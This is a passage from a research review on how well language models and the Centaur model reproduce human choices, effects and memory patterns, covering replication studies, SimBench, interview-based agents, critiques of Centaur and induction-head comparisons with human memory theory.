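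Most attempts to make the models answer more like people failed. Personas built from the details of 143 American participants did not make the answers more varied. When Gao and colleagues put sample answers in the prompt, the models' answers clustered around the samples, whether these were shallow or deep. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, also failed to match the human distribution. Only GPT-4o fine-tuned on the 108 students' choices succeeded, and that fine-tuning is close to giving it the answers. Newer models might play differently, and by now they may have been trained on papers about the game.

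### Effects in the right direction but too large

One game may not be representative, but Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In each experiment, participants read a made-up scenario in which some details differed between groups. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the experiments included nearly 700 tests of main effects (whether changing one detail changes the answers) and over 160 tests of interactions (whether the effect of one detail depends on another).

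The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis and colleagues (2024) found a bigger gap in studies of media effects, where 76% of main effects and 27% of interactions were reproduced. Interactions are a harder test than main effects of whether an agent follows the same rule as people, because the agent has to respond differently to the same change in different circumstances.

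The effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. Li Ning, who led the work, suggests that this is because every simulated participant is the same model, so answers vary less within each group. For example, praise might raise willingness to help from 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale in both people and agents. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the standardised effect is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. If the agents' answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, their standardised effect is 1.0, two and a half times the human one, even though the averages are the same.

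A more serious problem with the replication rates is that the models often produced significant effects where the original experiments had found none. They did so 68% to 83% of the time, about as often as they reproduced the effects that people did show. A significant result from these models is therefore weak evidence that people would show one, although Cui and colleagues point out that some of the human studies may have missed a real effect because their data were noisy. The rates may also overstate how well the models replicate human results, because the team adapted the materials when models misunderstood them or gave identical answers, and because the experiments had all been published, so their results may have been in the training data. Replication rates were lower on sensitive topics such as race and gender, where the models tended to choose ethically safe answers.

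Other work also finds that models match people better in effects than in distributions of responses. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine operations-management experiments. The Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters reproduced the results of seven and the 7-billion version reproduced three, but the models' responses were distributed differently from people's. In an extreme case, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, could not analyse six of 14 studies because GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer on every run.

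### Sixty auctions in a row

People also vary from one moment to the next, which a single question can't show. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had agents sell an item in 60 auctions. In each round the agent set a reserve price (the lowest it would accept) from 0 to 100, and one, four, seven or ten simulated bidders made offers. If the highest bid reached the reserve, the item sold for the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever was higher. They ran 40 agents on each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and gave each agent the demographic profile of a real participant.

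Average profit was almost the same for people (32.8 per round) and agents (33.0 to 34.5), so a study that compared only average profit would have found a match. But the agents' reserve prices were lower and less varied, with means of 16 to 23 and standard deviations of 8 to 12, compared with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 23 for people. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the program draws each token, made little difference.

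Feng and colleagues conclude that the agents converged on rational, profit-maximising behaviour. For the auctions this seems too strong. In standard auction theory, the best reserve price r solves

r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r)

where F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at r or less, and f is the corresponding density. For the two distributions of values that Feng and colleagues used, the solutions are about 42 and 63. The agents' averages were further from both than the human average was. They earned slightly more because they were steadier and because a low reserve rarely prevents a sale.

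The number of bidders does not appear in the equation, so it should not affect the reserve. But people raised their reserves as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. The agents also raised theirs between one bidder and four, but then levelled off at 20 to 26. People and agents partly share this mistake, which is some evidence that they share a rule. The evidence is weaker because economists had already published papers about the mistake, and the models may have learned it from them.

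Feng and colleagues varied the guidance in three steps. The agents first played without any, then with instructions to seek or avoid risk. These instructions moved their prices in the expected direction but left them tightly clustered, and agents told to avoid risk behaved much like agents told nothing. In the last step, each agent received the first 30 rounds of a real person's record and had to continue it. The distance between the agent's price distribution and the person's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), fell from 0.62 without guidance to 0.31 when the agent was told to imitate the person. Even then, the agents varied less than people.

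They repeated the three steps with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing demand. If every demand from 0 to 300 is equally likely, the best order is 300 × (price − cost) / price, so a seller who buys at 3 and sells at 12 should order 225. People's orders varied widely from round to round, whereas the agents stayed close to the best order, so the description of them as rational does fit in this experiment.

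Feng and colleagues call their approach process-oriented because it tracks choices over time. In this report's terms, it still tests for distribution and rule matches, because a sequence of prices does not show the steps that produced each price.

### Predicting a crowd

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, test the distribution match on a much larger scale. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to personality tests, and had 45 models predict how a described group would split over the options. The score compares the model's error with that of someone who gives every option the same probability:

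score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

The error is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 80% of people would flip a switch and 20% would not, an even split is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 90% and 10% is off by 10, so it scores 100 × (1 − 10/30), or about 67. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average error of an even split over the whole dataset.)

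The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than assuming an even split among the answers. Models did best on ordinary survey opinions and worse on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped to 39.5 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, rose only from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned more. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational for questions that people answer by rule of thumb.

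Their results also help explain why agents vary so little. They compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but lowered it on questions where people are most divided. Tuning seems to make the model better at the task but also narrow its answers, and the narrowing does the most harm when people's real answers are spread out.

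The tuned models in SimBench wrote out percentages for a whole group. These are forecasts, and a pollster can forecast how farmers will vote without thinking like a farmer. Hu and colleagues found that these percentages were consistently closer to the human data than the probabilities the same models gave to each answer. So a tuned model can describe the variety in a population better than it can produce it, which is a problem for a simulation that runs the model once per resident.

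Newer models forecast surveys well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples, predicted the results of European opinion surveys with an error of about 6 points. They predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 83% and 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model that used only demographics.

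### Simulating particular people

Agents may be too uniform because their personas usually contain only a few demographic facts. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They built an agent for each person by putting the interview transcript in the prompt. Each person and their agent answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. The people repeated everything except the interview two weeks later.

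This study became famous for the figure of 85%, from an early analysis with GPT-4o. It does not mean that the agents gave the right answer 85% of the time. People often change their answers within two weeks, so the figure is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

The revised analysis uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. In the games, the error is the average distance from the person's choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

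| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Normalised | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (for games, the average choice) | 59.3% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Agent with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Agent with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

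Giving everyone the most popular answer already scores 75% (first row), so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy about individuals also does not guarantee a distribution match, since this method is usually right even though everyone in its simulated population gives the same answer to each question. The interviews still helped. Answers from agents with only demographics had 70% of the human standard deviation, while those from agents with interviews and survey answers had 87%.

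The interviews did not help in the games, which involved sharing money, trusting a stranger and contributing to a common pot, and the agents did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park, Zou and colleagues attribute this to hyper-rationality, since the agents came closer than people did to choosing what would earn the most money. Hagendorff and colleagues had used the same word for GPT-4 on very different tasks. One possible reason is that an interview reveals what people value but not how they act on it when money or their reputation is at stake. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, on other participants' data lowered the error to 0.24, but the model then gave nearly everyone the same answer and was too generous.

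The five experiments test for a rule match, and the result resembles what Cui and colleagues found. The agents predicted well which effects would be larger (a correlation of 0.92, though over only five studies), but their effects were far too big. The median inflation was 8.2 times for agents with demographics and 4.9 times for those with interviews and survey answers. If the answers in the experiments were about as compressed as those in the survey, Li Ning's explanation can't account for all of this. A standard deviation at 70% of the human one would inflate effects by only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 times, so the agents must also have reacted too strongly to the details that the experimenters changed.

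Park, Zou and colleagues also looked at where the correct survey answers came from. Participants had stated the answer outright in the interview for about one question in ten, and had given some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no job, and so answer that they have no supervisor at work. The student gives the same answer without needing to infer it.

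## Models trained on human choices: the dispute over Centaur

Most of the models in those experiments were general assistants, not trained to choose as people do. An obvious remedy is to train a model on records of human choices. Centaur is the most ambitious attempt. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in words. They also see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people learn, remember and decide. Their critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well, but deny that it brings such a theory closer.

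### How Centaur was made

Binz and colleagues gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, the choice and any feedback. In one task, the text describes a tree's leaves and branches, records that the person pressed J to reject it, and gives the points that followed. The collection, called Psych-101, is mostly learning and decision tasks and leaves out experiments that cannot be expressed in text.

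They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and kept those weights fixed. Next to each large table of weights W they added two thin tables, L₁ and L₂, and trained only these. The method is called low-rank adaptation:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the input to that part of the network, and α scales the addition. The thin tables are eight numbers wide. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 2 × 8 × 8,000 = 128,000. The additions to the whole model equaled 0.15% of its original size. During training, the model predicted the text of each session, but only its errors on the human choices changed the new weights.

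### How well it predicts

Binz and colleagues score a model by its negative log-likelihood (NLL). For each trial, they take the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually chose, and average over T choices:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(actual choice)

A perfect model scores 0, and lower is better. Suppose someone plays two slot machines four times and chooses left, left, left, right. A model that gives each machine 50% every time scores −ln 0.5, or 0.69. One that gives left 75% every time scores (3 × 0.29 + 1.39) / 4, or 0.56. One that gives left 99% every time predicts three of the four choices correctly but scores 1.16, worse than guessing, because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

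The first test used the 10% of participants whose data Binz and colleagues had kept out of training. The other tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three slot machines in place of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
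| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that gave every choice people actually made a probability of 64% would score 0.44, compared with 0.56 for a model that gave 57%. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers. Centaur beat the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, in all but one experiment.

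But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. For the task with three slot machines, Binz and colleagues reused parameters from a task with two machines. The resulting score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 (ln 3) expected from guessing among three options.

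### Whether Centaur uses the task

People's choices often depend on their previous ones. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. Centaur beat the specialised models in some experiments even without a description of the task, and did worse than them in others once Xie and Zhu removed the person's earlier choices.

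Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

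However, Centaur still fit people's choices significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information that the alterations removed. The order to answer J is also an odd test of a model trained to predict people, because the rest of the text showed a participant who plainly was not obeying it. To predict the next choice, Centaur had to ignore the order. Removing the instructions also left the trees, the choices and the points in place, and a reader could work out most of the task from these.

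A person's earlier choices are also legitimate evidence about them. A waiter who predicts a regular's order from last week's may have learned something about the regular's tastes. The worry is that Centaur uses *only* the earlier choices, which Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested more thoroughly. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text in stages. They then measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing was left:

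retention = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − original NLL)

where k is the number of options. If there are two options and removing the instructions worsens the score from 0.50 to 0.53, retention is (0.69 − 0.53) / (0.69 − 0.50), or about 0.84.

| Text that remained | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The choices, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and received | −0.12 |
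| The choices alone | −0.26 |

These averages cover 27 experiments and eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They are consistent with Liu and Ding's finding that removing the instructions barely reduces performance. But without the content of what people saw and received, the models did worse than guessing. Part of that drop may have occurred because the vague sentences were unlike anything in training. Still, the choices alone were clearly not enough in most tasks, although they were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined.

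Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. This hardly affected the models' predictions in a task with independent trials, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that had only learned to continue a sequence would be unlikely to show this difference. Oh and Gobet did not run these tests on Centaur, but it was trained in a similar way to the models they tested, so the strong version of the shortcut claim is probably wrong.

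### When the model makes its own choices

In all of these tests, the model received a real person's record and had to predict that person's next choice. An agent in a simulation has no such record and has to continue from its own choices. A model can predict a person's next choice well and still simulate a whole series of choices badly.

A player might pull the left lever 50 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and then pull the right lever 50 times. A rule that assigns a 95% chance to the player's previous choice would correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, with an excellent NLL of 0.08. When the same rule makes its own choices, it switches levers at random about once every 20 trials, regardless of what they pay.

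Namazova and colleagues ran a test much like this, in which one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a standard learning model better than the original Llama did. When Centaur and Llama made their own choices, Centaur adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test from outside Psych-101, where the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur stuck to the old rule and stopped following correct rules more often than people do.

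Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind, with better results. One used the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice left or six. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and an equivalence test confirmed that the difference was less than three points. Centaur also seemed to explore uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how behaviour changed with the number of choices left. People explore more when they have enough choices left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this effect.

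An agent can earn as much as people do on average without responding to the horizon as they do, so these results conflict less than they seem to. In this report's terms, Binz and colleagues found an average match, and Namazova and colleagues found that the rule match failed. The rule match matters more for a simulation meant to predict what happens under new conditions.

Binz and colleagues also found something closer to a distribution match in the two-step task. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other's planet the rest of the time. There the player picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a rocket flies to the other's planet and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again, while one who plans ahead will switch rockets, because the other one usually flies to that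 planet. Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan, and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same spread.

### Human limits

People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that its reaction times differed considerably from people's. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can produce "wildly implausible behaviour".

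The digit result arises because the digits are in the prompt, the model can refer back to any of them, and training on people's choices did not remove that ability. This might never affect a simulation of short gambling games, but it would affect one in which agents hear a long list of rumours, because Centaur could use details that a person would have forgotten.

Psych-101 also records reaction times as text. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, cite a task in which the participant presses a button "in 753.0ms". Centaur produces such a number by predicting the next piece of text, so the number is unrelated to how long the computation took. People are slower when a choice is more uncertain, so Binz and colleagues instead calculated how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options. A statistical model using this measure explained 87% of the variation in human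 response times, compared with 75% when the measure came from Llama and 77% when it came from the specialised models. Da Pelo and colleagues object that the measure comes entirely from the predicted choices. A model that predicts choices well will therefore also do well on response times, and the result adds little evidence about how Centaur reaches its predictions.

They also scored Centaur on their Minimal Cognitive Grid, using the two-step task. The largest part of the score depends on whether a model has the mechanisms that a theory of human learning requires:

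| Mechanism | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Updates its estimates step by step after feedback | 1/3 | 0 |
| Plans with a representation of which rocket leads where | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeps information between the first choice and the outcome | 1/6 | 1 |
| Has a memory limited to a few items | 1/6 | 0 |

This gives Centaur about 0.17 for structure. It scored 0.37 for generality, because it cannot see or move, and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counts for half of the total and the other two scores for a quarter each, so Centaur's total is 0.42 out of 1.

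The zero for limited memory fits what Bowers found, but the first two zeros are less well supported. Da Pelo and colleagues give them because Centaur's weights do not change during the task and because it has no explicit planning component. A network with fixed weights can still carry a running estimate in its internal activity as it reads more of the session, and it might also represent the rockets' routes internally. Finding out whether Centaur does either would require examining its internal activity, and the grid includes no such test.

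### The brain-imaging result

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They trained a linear model to predict activity in each brain region from Centaur's internal activity on the same trials. Predictions based on Centaur's activity consistently correlated better with the real scans than predictions based on Llama's.

They repeated the analysis with scans of five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer of the network showed a significant difference. This analysis was mainly a check that training on choices had not damaged the match in an unrelated setting, and it can't support much more than that.

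The two-step result is larger but may have a simple explanation. Centaur predicted activity best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's accuracy there may reflect how well it predicts choices. Orr and colleagues likewise suspect that Centaur matches the brain better than Llama only because it predicts behaviour better. They add that the link between Centaur and the brain is very indirect, because it depends on a separate linear model for every person and region.

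Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easy it is to get such correlations. They prompted general models to write out activity values for 14 brain regions and got correlations of up to 0.93 with real scans, compared with a peak of about 0.37 for Centaur. But they had given the models an example of the pattern, so a model could score well on their measure by repeating it. They also correlated values across regions within a trial, whereas Binz and colleagues had predicted each region's activity. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two numbers are not comparable.

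### Getting close without the training

Da Pelo and colleagues make a similar argument about behaviour. They gave five general models a document about the two-step task and compared their answers with human choices. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58, where lower is better. Centaur scored slightly better, at 0.51. If models with no training on Psych-101 can come this close, Centaur's score seems less special.

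However, the document listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which human players have to learn by trial and error. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, both close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. They also had to estimate each probability from 150 repeated answers, because they could not always get the models' own probabilities. So the experiment does not show that general models match Centaur under the conditions people faced, though the warning about the ascription fallacy does not depend on the experiment.

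Tests on new tasks give better evidence that Centaur's training generalizes only to a limited extent. Oh and Gobet tried their 14 models on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. All 14 had beaten the best model without such training on the original experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, found something similar with a new dataset of 261,551 choices by 591 people across 12 tasks. Averaged over three training runs, their version of Centaur predicted slot-machine choices better than Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two general models without the training, but did worse on trade-offs between options, such as safe and risky gambles.

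Asano and colleagues collected this dataset because Psych-101 doesn't track the same person across experiments. Their own model, Cross-Centaur, uses a person's choices in one task to predict their choices in another. When the two tasks came from different categories, it scored 0.720 on trade-offs (lower is better), compared with 0.802 for their version of Centaur and 0.735 for the best model not trained on human choices. The gain disappeared unless the earlier choices came from the same person. Some habits therefore carry over between tasks, and a model can learn them. A simulation needs this consistency if the same resident is to be cautious with both money and rumours.

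Binz and colleagues have since built a larger dataset, Psych-201. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) used it to find that base models, which have only learned to predict text, predict human choices better with each generation. Post-training makes them worse at this, and the decline is larger in newer models. This fits the SimBench finding that instruction tuning hurts most where people disagree, and suggests that the commercial models behind most agents are a poor starting point for imitating people.

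### Reading about an experiment and taking part in one

Orr and colleagues have a more basic objection. A participant in an experiment sees colours, presses buttons and wants the reward, whereas Centaur receives a transcript about a participant and predicts how it continues. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given people the text version of an experiment to see whether they behave as they did in the original, so it is unclear whether the two versions measure the same thing.

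*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) uses a thought experiment to dispute Centaur's generality. In it, a demon can identify the exact task that any agent is performing, including the procedure the agent uses. The demon compares Centaur's 160 experiments in all 12,720 possible pairs and finds that Centaur performs the same task every time: it reads the beginning of a story and finishes it. The paper concludes that Centaur has no claim to be general because it does only one thing.

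This claim is too strong. At a similar level of description, a person in a computer-based experiment also does only one thing: look at a screen and press a key. Whether Centaur handles memory tasks and gambling tasks in the same way depends on what happens inside the network between reading and predicting, which the demon's description leaves out. Still, predicting a participant's choices does not make Centaur a participant, just as forecasting how farmers will vote does not make a pollster a farmer.

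Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur rules out too few possible results. Older unified theories such as Soar and ACT-R do not allow, for example, memories to become easier to recall merely because time has passed. A network like Centaur could probably learn to predict data showing that pattern as readily as it learns real data. Binz and colleagues have a partial answer, since the trained model does seem specific to people. In economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35%. However, this result shows what Centaur learned from human data, and the objection is that the same training method would have fit almost any data.

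### What a good fit is worth

The strongest argument for Centaur is that accurate prediction can help people find better explanations. Binz and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They gave the data to the language model DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. But Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule was missing some predictable part of people's choices.

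They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a blend:

score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, and all except the first like product B. A gets 1.125 on the weighted part and 2 on the count, while B gets 0.875 and 3. The blend favours A if σ is above 0.8, so a person who puts enough weight on the best expert will choose A even though B has more good ratings. The new model, which anyone can read, performed about as well as Centaur, with a score of 71.7.

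Centaur was useful here because it showed which choices a theory should be able to explain, and it could do that without thinking like a person. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further by using Centaur in place of participants. An AI system designed experiments, ran each on 25 simulated people, and developed theories from the results. In both cases, the final check was against human data, and some of the AI system's theories also held for real people in experiments kept aside for testing.

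Oh and Gobet recommend much the same use. They treat the score of a model trained on human choices as an estimate of how predictable people are in a given task, and therefore of how much a theory could improve. The score shows only that people are at least this predictable, since a better model might predict their choices more accurately. Because the training transferred so badly, it is safest to rely on the score only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

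Fit alone can't show that a model reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices, because training directly rewards the match. Networks of very different sizes can also reach nearly the same score. On Psych-101, Oh and Gobet's model with 0.6 billion parameters and larger added tables scored 0.513, and one 23 times its size with smaller added tables scored 0.516. Their reproduction of Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.524. We can't tell from these scores which of the three, if any, weighs evidence as people do.

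## Evidence from inside the models

Since networks can reach the same score in different ways, researchers have also looked at what happens before a model answers. With an open model, they can record the activity of every component, then remove a component and run the model again. They can also compare a model's activity with brain recordings and its word-by-word predictions with people's reading times, or read the reasoning it writes before answering.

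### How a model finds an earlier word

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Components called attention heads move information from one token to another.

Suppose the prompt is "flour salt yeast water flour salt" and the model has to predict the next word. At the last word, a head computes a query, a vector that represents what to look for. It compares the query with a vector from each earlier word, called a key, and gives closer matches higher scores. It then turns the scores into weights:

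weight of a word = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the words

If the first four words score 0, 1, 4 and 1 (ignoring the repeats), "yeast" gets 89% of the weight, so most of the information the head collects comes from "yeast".

An induction head gives a high weight to the word that followed the current word last time. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with the word before it, so "yeast" carries the mark "after salt". At the second "salt", the induction head finds the word with that mark, "yeast", and makes it more probable as the next word. Alternatively, the earlier head can find the first "salt" and fetch its position, 2, and the induction head then looks for the word at position 3.

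### A theory of human memory with similar steps

The route through positions resembles the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential theory of human memory. CMR explains how people behave in free recall, where they study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling "salt", people tend to recall a word that was near it in the list, and more often a later word than an earlier one.

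According to CMR, people have a mental context that drifts as each word arrives:

new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

Here β controls how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps its length at 1. The theory links each word to the context in which it arrived. Recalling a word brings back its context, which cues other words with similar contexts. With β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8, "salt" is present in the context with strength 0.6 when "yeast" arrives and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 when "water" arrives. "Salt" was absent from the context when "flour" arrived, so it is a better cue for the words that came after it than for "flour". It still cues "flour" to some extent, because the two words had similar contexts.

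| Step | Induction head (route through positions) | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The second "salt" | "Salt", just recalled |
| First look-up | The position of the earlier "salt" | The context in which "salt" arrived |
| Second look-up | The word at the next position | Words with similar contexts |

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues showed that CMR's equations can be rewritten as a pair of attention heads like these (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). They also fitted CMR to the attention patterns in 12 models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted drift rates were similar to those of people.

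Ji-An and colleagues then removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best. In most models, this did more damage than removing random heads to the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. But they point out that these heads may be useful for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory.

People rarely write down the steps by which they remember things, so copying from human text explains this resemblance less convincingly than it explains matching behaviour. Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, found a similar mapping in older translation networks, which engineers had developed to translate well, not to imitate memory. They suggest that people and networks may both retrieve things by their context because it is a good way to search a memory.

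### Where the resemblance fails

An attention pattern is only one step in producing an answer, and the answers look less human than the attention patterns do. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues trained GPT-2 models for *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) and found that the attention of most induction heads faded within two to four tokens. In people, the tendency to recall neighbouring items together holds over a wide range of time scales. The models' outputs mostly favoured the next token, and this preference disappeared when the team removed the induction heads, which made up about 5% of all heads.

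Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list, and averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles. A person would be most likely to recall the word after the repeated one, then the word before it, then the word two places after it, and so on outwards. The results for the instruction-tuned Mistral, Qwen and Gemma peaked only at the next word, and Llama's barely peaked at all. Llama could still repeat a list of 14 letters when the prompt contained examples of the task, going from each letter to the correct next one 98% of the time. That fell to 28% when the team removed 50 induction heads, but only to 90% when they removed 50 random heads.

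*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same team had already found a peak at the next word in Mamba models, which have no attention heads. So this pattern of recall does not show which mechanism produced it.

Induction heads also seem to do less than researchers once thought. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This ability depended mainly on other heads, which encode the task compactly. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heds did about as little harm as removing random ones, provided the task-coding heads stayed in place. Induction heads do matter for what Ji-An and colleagues measured, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *How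 Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same difference between the two kinds of head in three more models.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some induction heads copy single tokens while others copy whole words by their meaning. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The word-copying heads may matter more in a simulated town, where agents usually pass on news in their own words.

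### Remembering a novel and forgetting digits

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and language models remember the order of passages in a novel. Ninety-seven people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days judged which of two 50-word passages came first. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered the same questions with the whole novel in the prompt. Both people and models did better when the passages were further apart, and the 8B model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance.

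In each model, a single attention head recovered a signal for how far into the book a passage came. Removing this signal cut accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance. This fits the theory that human memory also contains a time signal, but people might work out the order from the plot instead, since a murder comes before its solution. The models did about as well after Pink and colleagues shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences, so they did not need the plot. Getting people to read a shuffled novel is hard, so we don't know whether they would do as well. People and models could still be using different procedures that produce the same distance effect.

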